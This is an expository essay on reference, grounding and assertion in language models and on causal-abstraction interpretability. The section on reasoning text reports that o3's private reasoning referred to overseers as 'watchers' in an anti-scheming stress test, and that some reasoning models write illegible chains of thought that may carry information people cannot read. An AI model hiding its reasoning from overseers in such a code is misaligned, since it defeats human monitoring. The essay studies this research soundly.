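Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that knowing which sentences are true doesn't settle what their words refer to. Suppose a greenhouse contains a tomato plant, a heater and a watering can, and a tiny language has three names and three predicates. A deviant interpretation replaces the plant with the heater, the heater with the can, and the can with the plant, both in what the names refer to and in what the predicates apply to.

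| Expression | Usual interpretation | Deviant interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the plant" | the plant | the heater |
| "the heater" | the heater | the can |
| "the can" | the can | the plant |
| "is alive" | applies to the plant | applies to the heater |
| "is metal" | applies to the heater and the can | applies to the can and the plant |
| "warms" | relates the heater to the plant | relates the can to the heater |

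"The heater warms the plant" is true on the usual interpretation. On the deviant one, the sentence is about the can and the heater, but it is still true because "warms" now relates the can to the heater. "The can is alive" is false on both interpretations.

The same holds for every sentence. Let π be the function that makes the replacements. If a name refers to the object o and a predicate applies to the objects in the set S, the deviant interpretation assigns them π(o) and π(S). Since o is in S exactly when π(o) is in π(S), every simple sentence keeps its truth value. So does every sentence built with "not", "and" or "or", because its truth value depends only on those of its parts. Sentences with "something" and "everything" also keep their truth values, because π reaches every object exactly once. With three objects there are 3! = 6 interpretations of this kind, including the usual one,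 and with n objects there are n!.

Putnam's own example also covers circumstances that don't actually obtain. He reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" with definitions that depend on the circumstances:

- If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees.
- If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words refer to cats and mats.
- If no cat is on a mat, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to quarks, and cherries are never on quarks.

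The reinterpreted sentence is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original, although in the actual world it is about fruit. Someone who only wanted to know whether a cat was on a mat could use either interpretation. The argument therefore casts much more doubt on what single words refer to than on what information whole sentences carry.

### Charity and natural properties

The philosopher Donald Davidson called the task of interpreting a speaker from scratch *radical interpretation*. His interpreter starts from behaviour. She might notice that Kurt accepts the sentence "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. But what Kurt accepts depends on his beliefs and the meanings of his words, and she knows neither. Davidson's solution is a *principle of charity*. The interpreter assumes that Kurt is mostly right and mostly consistent by her standards, and looks for meanings that make him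 so. Davidson accepted that several sets of meanings might pass this test. He compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperatures with different numbers.

David Lewis gave his interpreter much more information. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), she knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his brain and his history, and asks how these facts determine what he believes, wants and means. Under Lewis's version of charity, she should take Karl to believe and want roughly what would be reasonable for someone with his life history, which allows him to be wrong where his evidence is misleading.

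Charity alone can't rule out the deviant interpretation of the greenhouse language, because every sentence has the same truth value under that interpretation as under the usual one. Lewis later argued that words refer, other things being equal, to *natural* properties, which mark real similarities between things. Being metal is a fairly natural property, while being either this can or this plant is not.

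One could also require that "can" refer to whatever usually causes people to say "can". Putnam replied that this requirement is only one more sentence, and that we can reinterpret the word "causes" along with the others. Lewis answered that the causal relation itself must hold, however we interpret the word "causes". An interpretation that breaks this requirement is wrong even if it makes the sentence stating the requirement true. Lewis's answer seems right to me, but it works only if there is a fact about which relation or which properties matter.

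Language models suit Lewis's version better than Davidson's. Engineers can record a model's weights and every step of its training, but it is hard to observe which sentences a model accepts as true, because with the right prompt it will continue either an astronomy textbook or a pamphlet arguing that the earth is flat.

### Does the training text carry its meaning along?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. The weights alone then couldn't make "heater" refer to heaters.

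This counts against finding a word's reference inside the model, but many philosophers don't expect to find it inside people either. According to *externalism*, reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ. Even before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, "water" referred to XYZ on Twin Earth and to H₂O on Earth.

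In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) use externalism to defend the view that a language model's words can refer. They compare two cases in which someone comes across the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants happen to trace it in the sand. In the other, Luke, a logic student, sends it in a text message after reading it in a very short article, his only source on Peano. Gödel actually proved the theorem, so Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants haven't said anything.

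Luke's knowledge of Peano can't explain this, since his only substantial belief about Peano is false and fits Gödel better. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to history, because Luke belongs to a speech community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. In the same way, people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by calling an elm a beech.

A model trained on the article that Luke read would receive a string with the same history. Luke has had no contact with Peano either, so the model's lack of contact is no objection. Mandelkern and Linzen think the important question is whether the model belongs to the speech community. They point out that chatbots use language in fairly ordinary ways, but say that they have no decisive argument. They also distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything.

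### Bats, boots and aardvarks

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but think that a word also needs a speaker's intention. In their example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would still judge that Sita said something false, even though her sentence would be true if "bat" meant a cricket bat. Her intention seems to determine which sentence she uttered.

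The meaning of many other words also depends on the speaker's intentions. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car or a shoe, depending on whether the speaker is using British or Canadian English. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a system without intentions produces these sentences, there is no fact about what it has said. They also cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they learned it from. For example, a person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor.

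A child can have the intentions they require without being able to describe them. The speaker only needs to say "bat" because of a concept of the flying animal, rather than of the cricket bat. The dispute is therefore partly about how models work, and one of their arguments on this point is weak. They claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning is in play. This is true of the starting vector, but as *The Vector Grounding Problem* explains, language models learn representations that depend on context, so the vector for "bat" can change when words like "cave" or "wicket" come before it. If the changed vector affects what the model writes next, the model has something like Sita's two concepts.

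Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reply that any set of vectors allows many interpretations. For the same reason, they argue, a model that follows the logical rules for "and", such as inferring A from "A and B", need not mean "and" by the word. An AND gate in an electrical panel has the same structure, but its 1s and 0s needn't stand for true and false sentences.

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever try to explain what AI output means without appealing to intentions. They argue that theories of meaning rely too heavily on the human case and need to be more general. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye report their account, a system can refer to whatever object is the dominant source of a body of information received in training. A name in a credit-scoring program could then refer to a loan applicant because the data in her file came from her, even if most of it was wrong.

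This theory fits a program with a separate file for each person better than it fits a language model. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the dominant source of what a model learned about the name, the theory seems to imply that the model refers to him even when it tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise this objection and add that most causal relations don't make the effect a representation of its cause. A defender could count the customer's details in the prompt as a source too, but the principle, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote it, mentions only information given in training.

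### Training as a source of meaning

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière say that an internal state is about something if it meets two conditions: it carries information about that thing, and evolution, learning or training selected it because it carries that information. The second condition makes error possible. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire isn't a mistake, because nothing selected smoke to indicate fire. Neurons that evolved to detect edges, however, make a mistake when they respond and there is no edge.

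They argue that language models can meet the first condition through people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, and our thoughts are about it only because of what others have said and written. A model is connected to uranium in the same way, through what people have written. For the second condition, they rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If developers reward accurate answers, training keeps internal states that help the model produce them, and whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is.

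In practice, though, the reward often comes from people's judgements. *The Vector Grounding Problem* describes a common method in which people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model trains against those predictions. Suppose the people are right about 950 facts out of 1,000 and wrong about 50. A model that tracked their opinions would earn the full reward, whereas one that tracked the facts would lose it 50 times. If anything, this training favours models that track opinions. The argument is stronger when the reward comes from a test that doesn't depend on opinion, such as running a program to see whether it works.

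Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough in some formal domains. A network that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the position of the pieces, because this helps it predict the next move. They don't think a match in structure is enough without such a history. Researchers have found that models' representations of colour words have a geometry close to that of a standard colour space, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that mappings between two structured sets are trivially easy to find, which is the same problem as with Putnam's rock.

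Cameras and a robot body aren't enough to make a language model represent the world. In one thought experiment, brain implants called sensorigraphs record everything that millions of people see, hear and do, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would link the word "dog" to barks and fur, but, like a language model, it would still receive only data that people had produced. A robot is a better candidate for representing the world if its training rewards states that help it act successfully. Attaching an already trained language model to a robot doesn't change what the model's states are for.

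*The Vector Grounding Problem* also allows for a model's states to have meanings that no human word expresses. Training may select states that track features useful for predicting text or earning reward, and these features may group things differently than our concepts do. A model's state for "cold" could then mean only roughly what we mean by the word.

### Those who deny that models are grounded

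In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed an influential thought experiment against grounding. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages without ever seeing what they are about. It then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. *The Vector Grounding Problem* notes that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and changes the story so that the people might never notice the octopus. Its messages still seem to have no meaning of their own, but the reason can no longer be that it imitates people badly.

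Mandelkern and Linzen describe a case that suggests the opposite. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, connected to the world only by a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that his words refer, although he has had no more contact with coconuts than the octopus has. Unlike a language model, Izzy has a human mind, so the case shows that text can be enough contact for someone who can form intentions, but leaves open whether a model can form them.

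In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that models get around the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a person's question to a set of claims about the world. In the first, an ideally informed person consults reliable texts and interprets them. In the second, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. The model hallucinates if the second route yields a claim that the first wouldn't support. A hallucination can therefore be true by luck, and an answer can be false without being a hallucination if the texts are false.

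A language model produces strings, and the user takes the last step of interpreting them as claims. This matters when a prompt is ambiguous. Suppose two people type "Can I leave the bat in the greenhouse overnight?", one about an animal and one about a cricket bat. An answer that is safe for both can contain only claims that hold on both readings. Floridi and colleagues express this as the intersection of the two sets of supported claims. The answer could include a warning that damp heat might do harm, but not a recommendation to use linseed oil, which is suitable only for the cricket bat.

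Their diagram also includes an arrow for direct experience, which runs from people to the world and has no counterpart for models. That difference is real, but most people have no direct experience of uranium either, so it doesn't separate their word "uranium" from a model's. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, takes the middle position that models may have a derivative kind of reference that depends on language. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of grounding is at issue but thinks the problem is still unsolved.

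### Does a model assert anything?

A sentence can have a meaning without anyone asserting it. If someone photocopies a page that says "The greenhouse is cold", the copy means what the original means, but the photocopier hasn't asserted anything and can't lie. The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald suggest that language models are somewhat like photocopiers. In their view, the models' outputs derive meaning from their training texts, because training makes the outputs sensitive to whether people can understand them.

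Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopier preserves the meaning of a particular text, whereas a model produces new texts. In their view, a model's output has only *ersatz* meaning, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. For example, a chatbot may answer the question "Can any mammals fly?" by saying that a bat is a mammal and can fly. We take "bat" to mean the animal because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false. We can learn true things through this pretence. But if the model asserts nothing, its output isn't testimony, and our reasons for relying on it must be more like those we have for relying on an instrument.

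Some accounts of assertion don't depend on the speaker's intentions. In *AI Assertion*, the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that a system makes assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing and others can sanction it for getting things wrong. They hold that a model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, and that one fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first but fails the second. A company can still use a model to make assertions on its behalf, as it might use a spokesperson. In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne instead propose that chatbots make *proto-assertions*, an intermediate category based on how children learn to assert.

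Butlin and Viebahn's first requirement resembles Millikan's account of descriptive signals. It also explains why the same sentence can have a different status in different settings. If a model continues a short story with "The greenhouse is cold", the sentence's function is to fit the story, but if a chatbot fine-tuned for accuracy gives that sentence in answer to the greenhouse owner's question, its function is to be true. Whether the chatbot must also face consequences for being wrong in order to make an assertion depends on what one thinks assertion is for.

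### Measuring how well a symbol tracks the world

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested replacing the general question of grounding with an empirical one. In his proposal, an internal variable X is a symbol for a feature x, in a stated set of environments, if knowing X lets us predict x well in those environments. We can measure this by how much information X carries about x. He applied this test to the old question of whether a thermostat has beliefs about temperature, comparing a thermostat with an idealised superintelligent robot and a person trying to report the temperature correctly.

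| Environments | Thermostat | Motivated person | Idealised robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| controlled laboratory | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| ordinary surroundings | fails if its thermometer is in the sun | accurate | accurate |
| someone clumsily interferes | fails | usually accurate | accurate |
| a very intelligent adversary interferes | fails | fails | accurate |
| every possible environment | fails | fails | fails in some |

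In ordinary surroundings, the thermostat's variable tracks the current in its input wire much better than it tracks the room's temperature, so Armstrong thinks it is better to say the thermostat measures current. The person can move the thermometer into the shade or ignore it. Searle and McCarthy disagreed about whether a thermostat has beliefs, but they could agree on every entry in this table.

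Armstrong later found intruder detection a clearer example. In a greenhouse version, a motion alarm rings on 95 of 100 nights with an intruder and 5 of 100 nights without one, so when it rings, there is an intruder 95% of the time. If cats come in on 60 of the 100 nights without an intruder and always set it off, the alarm rings on those 60 nights and on about 2 of the other 40. There is then an intruder on only 95 of the 157 nights it rings, or about 61%. The alarm responds to movement, so it can't tell a cat from a burglar. A guard who looks through the window can, although a burglar dressed as a gardener might fool him too.

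The range of environments also limits which meanings we can tell apart. If a network has seen only black cats and white dogs, its output tracks "cat" and "black" equally well. Armstrong treats the two labels as synonyms within that range, and we would have to show the network a white cat to separate them. He says the same about rabbits and undetached rabbit parts, which no ordinary situation separates. Quine might accept this, since Armstrong gives up the search for one correct translation.

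The test also fails for a meteorologist who knows what "temperature" means but guesses it badly because she doesn't bother to check. Armstrong therefore widened the test to ask whether a person's model of a feature is reliable, for example whether she knows what sunlight does to a thermometer. Consistent false beliefs are a harder problem. If someone thinks a storm is coming whenever he sees a rabbit, his state predicts rabbits well and storms badly, so the test classifies it as a symbol for rabbits. Like Skyrms's measure of information, the test also can't distinguish reports from orders.

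Armstrong's approach distinguishes two connections that a language model's words might track. Snow and cold go together in the weather, and the words "snow" and "cold" go together in what people write. Armstrong suspected in 2020 that GPT-3 had learned only the second connection. A tester could check which one a model follows by using cases where people write false things about the weather. Armstrong also predicted that such models would stay near human ability because their symbols were ungrounded. That prediction has fared poorly in mathematics, where a model has since solved a problem in Epoch AI's hardest test set that no AI had solved before.

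### Translating messages between machines

So far the model has produced English words, so readers could at least start from the words' usual meanings. Networks that learn to cooperate can also develop their own signals. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied pairs of networks that had learned to send each other vectors of 64 numbers. In one game, two simulated cars had to cross an intersection without seeing each other. The vectors might have given each car's coordinates, or only indicated when a car entered and left the intersection.

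Nobody speaks both this code and English, so there are no parallel texts to learn from. Andreas and colleagues instead assumed that two messages have the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation. The method works as follows:

1. Record which messages the networks send in which situations, and which phrases people use when they play the same game.
2. For each message, use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each situation is, given the message and what the listener can see.
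3. Translate a network's message into the English phrase whose probabilities are closest to it, averaged over the contexts in which the two might occur.

The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. In an example adapted from one of theirs, one language has a word for each of three equally likely shapes, while the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. A listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape.

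| Message | Large triangle | Small pentagon | Large hexagon | Divergence from "hexagon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hexagon" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "many" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit |
| "few" | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

Matching beliefs translates "hexagon" as "many", which is vague but correct. Matching behaviour would translate it as "few", because a listener who wrongly believes the shape is a triangle will still pull the right lever. Andreas and colleagues chose beliefs because they wanted people to understand the networks as well as cooperate with them. They also proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the divergence is at most D (measured with natural logarithms), a rational listener loses at most √(2D) in expected reward from translation. If D is 0.005, the loss is at most 0.1. In the shapes example D is about 0.69, so the bound exceeds 1, which is the most a listener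 could lose anyway.

Translation worked well in simple games about colours and photographs of birds, but less well in the game with cars. The researchers recorded nearly 400 games between people. They gave a listener a translated message and two situations, and asked which one the sender was in, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Sender and listener | No translation | Random translation | Most frequent phrase in the same situations | Matching beliefs |
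|---|---|---|---|---|
| network to network | 85% | – | – | – |
| person to simulated person | 77% | – | – | – |
| person to network | – | 50% | 45% | 61% |
| network to simulated person | – | 50% | 45% | 57% |

The method beats the alternatives, but 57% is close to guessing. The simulated person adds uncertainty, since it agreed with real people only 77% of the time in this game. The result still shows why the most frequent phrase is a poor guide. People may say "ok" in almost any situation, so a listener learns very little from it.

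The method treats every message as a report about the sender's situation. If one car's message worked as the order "wait", the method would translate it into whatever English phrase best described where that car was. The method also compares whole messages, so one could still permute what their parts refer to, as Putnam did, but that hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether a car is about to enter the intersection.

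### Reasoning text that drifts from ordinary English

Invented codes have become relevant to language models again because of how developers train them to reason. A *reasoning model* writes a long stretch of private text before it answers, and training often rewards it only for a correct final answer. That reward doesn't depend on whether anyone but the model can follow the text.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in 2025 by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, includes excerpts from the private reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Some words had drifted only a little from their usual meanings. "Watchers", for example, seemed to mean people who might be overseeing the model. Others, such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "marinade", recurred in ways that make no obvious sense in English.

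In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose studied 14 reasoning models and found that, apart from Claude models, they often produced reasoning that was hard to read, then returned to clear English for the answer. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions. When he made a model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%.

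Jose discusses three explanations. The strange words may carry information in a code that people can't read. They may be side effects of training, which didn't penalize them. Or they may be *vestigial*, meaning that they happened to accompany correct answers during training, so the reward reinforced them although they didn't contribute to those answers. The fall in accuracy when the strange words were cut out suggests that at least some of the text was useful. But cutting them also leaves the model with a broken text unlike those it normally works from, and that alone could cause mistakes. When Jose had models answer the same questions repeatedly, he found no correlation between how legible the reasoning was and how well they did. One would expect a correlation if the strange words were an especially effective code.

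Belief matching suggests a more direct experiment, in which the model is its own listener. A researcher could replace "overshadow" with an ordinary phrase and check whether the model's probabilities for its next steps stay the same. If they do across many problems, the phrase is a good translation by the standard Andreas and colleagues used. If they also stay the same when she replaces the word with meaningless filler, the word was probably vestigial and there is nothing to translate.

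## Does finding an algorithm inside a network settle what it computes?

A researcher who wants to know what a neural network computes can change its input text, record every number inside it, and overwrite any of those numbers while it runs. If she finds an algorithm whose steps match the network's internal activity, this looks like better evidence than behaviour alone, because two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways. But the match depends on a rule that pairs the network's numbers with the algorithm's variables, and if any rule is allowed, she can match almost any algorithm to the network.

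### Intervening and translating

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. It compares two routes, as Hoare did for stored data, but the routes now include *interventions*, in which someone fixes part of the system by hand. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

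τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The left side is the result of intervening on the network, running it, and then translating the outcome. The right side is the result of running the algorithm with the translated intervention. The algorithm describes the network if the two sides are equal for every intervention that ω covers.

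Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both match or neither does. If 0s and 1s stand for the pictures, an algorithm for the task needs three steps, each of which is an XNOR gate:

1. Set B₁ to 1 if A₁ = A₂, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Set B₂ to 1 if A₃ = A₄, and to 0 otherwise.
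3. Set the output C to 1 if B₁ = B₂, and to 0 otherwise.

A small hand-built network does the same task. It has four inputs (x), a first layer of four numbers (h), a second layer of four numbers (k) and one output (y). Each layer multiplies the row of numbers before it by a matrix of weights, and a function called ReLU then replaces any negative result with 0. The table gives the three matrices column by column, so each row lists the weights that go into one number:

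| Matrix | Number | Weights on the four numbers before it |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | h₁ | 1, −1, 0, 0 |
| W₁ | h₂ | −1, 1, 0, 0 |
| W₁ | h₃ | 0, 0, 1, −1 |
| W₁ | h₄ | 0, 0, −1, 1 |
| W₂ | k₁ | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| W₂ | k₂ | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| W₂ | k₃ | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| W₂ | k₄ | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| W₃ | y | 1, 1, −0.99, −0.99 |

The first two numbers in h are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 if the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it doesn't. The other two numbers in h do the same for the second pair. If p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄, the second layer contains ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and the output is

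y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

This is 0.01 if exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise. The translation therefore sets B₁ to 1 if h₁ = h₂, B₂ to 1 if h₃ = h₄, and C to 1 if y = 0.

To test the translation, we run the network on a *base* input and a *source* input, then run it on the base input again with h₃ and h₄ copied from the source run. The last column shows what the algorithm does when we copy B₂ in the same way.

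| Run | First layer | Second layer | y | C from the network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base: 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1, C = 0 |
| source: 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0, C = 0 |
| base with h₃ and h₄ from the source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0, C = 1 |

The two routes agree. Both ordinary runs give C = 0, so the 1 in the last row can't be an answer carried over with the copied numbers.

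Researchers call this kind of copying an *interchange intervention*. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines *interchange-intervention accuracy* as the proportion of these interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The small network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of base and source. Testing both B₁ and B₂ on every pair takes 512 tests, and the network scores 100%. A score of 50% would be uninformative here, because the source and the base have the same B₂ in half of the pairs, and copying nothing would still give the right answer half of the time.

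More than one algorithm can get a perfect score. If B₁ and B₂ are instead 1 when the members of a pair differ, the third step still works, because two values are equal whenever their opposites are. This algorithm therefore also passes all 512 tests. Copying numbers between runs can't determine whether h₃ = h₄ stands for a 1 or a 0, just as measuring the voltages in a logic gate can't determine which level means "true".

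### Rotating the network's numbers

In the hand-built network, each of the algorithm's variables has its own neurons. Networks that learn from data usually spread a variable over many neurons, and each neuron carries parts of several variables. *Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with a network that rotates two bits by 20 degrees and then computes their AND. The bits 0 and 1 become 0.34 and 0.94, and the bits 1 and 1 become 1.28 and 0.60. The network's last step undoes the rotation and outputs 1 if the bits add up to 2.

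Suppose we want to change the first bit from 0 to 1 in the input 0, 1. If we copy only the first number from the run on 1, 1, we get 1.28 and 0.94. Undoing the rotation turns these into about 0.88 and 1.32. They add up to 2.2, so the output is 0, but the correct output for AND is 1. The experiment works if we undo the rotation, copy the first bit and then rotate again.

The rotation that exposes the bits is an example of an *alignment map*, a function that matches a network's internal states to the variables of a proposed algorithm. Nobody knows the right map for a trained network in advance, so a method called *distributed alignment search* learns one. It uses the proposed algorithm to work out what the output should be after each interchange intervention, then adjusts a rotation to make the network produce that output as often as possible. Geiger and colleagues report that this method found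 the three-step algorithm in a network that had learned the task with pairs, although researchers couldn't find it in the unrotated neurons.

The method searches for a map that makes the algorithm fit the network. If it can search only among rotations, success is informative because most algorithms would probably not fit. Success becomes less informative as the search includes more maps.

### Any network, any algorithm

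Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, success tells us nothing. Their theorem covers any algorithm that solves the network's task, and makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different internal states.
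- From every layer, the network can still reach every output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

Under these assumptions, some alignment map makes the network agree with the algorithm after every interchange intervention.

A lookup table shows how this is possible. Suppose 16 inputs produce 16 different states in some layer, and the algorithm has one variable, which is 0 or 1. The map can rewrite each state as a pair of the input and the variable's value for that input. Only 16 of the 32 possible pairs occur in ordinary runs. An intervention can create the others, such as "input 3, but with the variable flipped". The map can send each of these to any unused state from which the network gives the output the algorithm requires. The network then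 passes every test, because whoever built the map had already worked out the required outputs.

Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument about the rock. The mapping for the rock didn't cover "what if" questions, but the map here gives the right answer to every such question about the algorithm's variables.

The assumption that no layer loses information matters a great deal. The hand-built network violates it, since the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both produce a first layer of four zeros. A rival algorithm could compare A₁ with A₃ and A₂ with A₄, then check whether the two results are equal. It would give the right output for all 16 inputs, because the answer is 1 whenever the number of 1s is even. But A₁ equals A₃ in 0, 0, 0, 0 and not in 1, 1, 0, 0, so no map, however complicated, could recover that comparison from the four zeros. Language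 models don't seem to rule out rival algorithms in this way. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) almost certainly keep all the information about their input when their weights are random.

More than one interpretation can fit a network in less extreme cases too. Sutter and colleagues report that Maxime Méloux and others showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) says that there can also be more than one alignment between a given network and a given algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that perfect agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is.

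### Perfect scores from untrained models

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn three kinds of map. The first left the neurons unchanged, the second applied a linear map as expressive as a rotation, and the third passed the neurons through a reversible neural network, which they could make more complex by adding layers.

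They started with a small network that had learned the task with pairs. Linear maps matched the three-step algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the early layers contain the variables in a more usable form. When they used reversible networks as the maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so where the variables appeared to be depended on the type of map. The most complex maps scored over 80% even before the small network was trained.

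One algorithm was hard to match. It copies the first picture and then computes the answer in a single step, and it stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Further experiments suggested that the reversible networks were too small to learn the necessary map. Other algorithms were easy to match, although Geiger and colleagues describe this difficulty as if it were general.

In the second task, a language model reads text such as "Ana and Ben were in the greenhouse. Ben gave the can to" and has to continue with "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. It outputs B for ABAB and A for ABBA. The Pythia models tested had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only those with 160 million and 410 million learned the task.

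The maps nevertheless matched the algorithm to models of every size. Interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% even in untrained models with random weights. These models fail the task, so they can't be running an algorithm for it. But their internal states still vary with the names and their order, and changing those states changes the output, which was enough for the map to supply the rest of the computation.

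The complexity of the map was more informative than the score. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was almost perfect from the start. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's accuracy. Training apparently made the variable easier to extract.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow every map, they can find any algorithm they like. There is no agreed limit between these extremes on which maps to allow.

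### Allowing only linear maps

The most common policy is to allow only linear maps. This rules out lookup tables, and it would have kept most researchers from attributing the name algorithm to an untrained model. The policy assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, that networks encode variables along directions or in flat subspaces of their internal states.

The evidence is mixed on whether networks store variables linearly. Researchers have used linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, grammar and several other tasks. But when small recurrent networks learned to repeat sequences, they stored symbols in "onion" representations, where a vector's direction gives the symbol and its length gives the symbol's position. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly, but this is weak support for the hypothesis if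 researchers have mostly searched with linear maps.

Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a thought experiment about a model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". Suppose one number in a layer, g, is −1 for a male subject and 1 for a female one, and nothing later in the network uses it. Another number, n, is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and it determines the verb. The pair (g, n) is then (−1, −1) for "the man" and (1, −1) for "the woman".

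Now take a linear, easily reversed map that rewrites (g, n) as (g, n − g). The man's numbers become (−1, 0) and the woman's become (1, −2). If we copy the first number from the woman's run into the man's, we get (1, 0), and reversing the map gives g = 1 and n = 1. The model now continues "The man" with "are". Only the map connects gender to the verb, but the experiment makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a variable a *parasite feature*. They prove that a linear map can create one whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. They also prove a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions.

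They also found parasite features in real models. In Pythia-1B, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made the subject's gender control the verb's number. That result is hard to believe, but another was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the units to the tens, and researchers had proposed that Llama 3.1 8B does the same. If so, copying "no carry" from the sum 18 + 11 should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations hadn't turned up a carry variable, but a search using the more flexible map turned up one that worked well.

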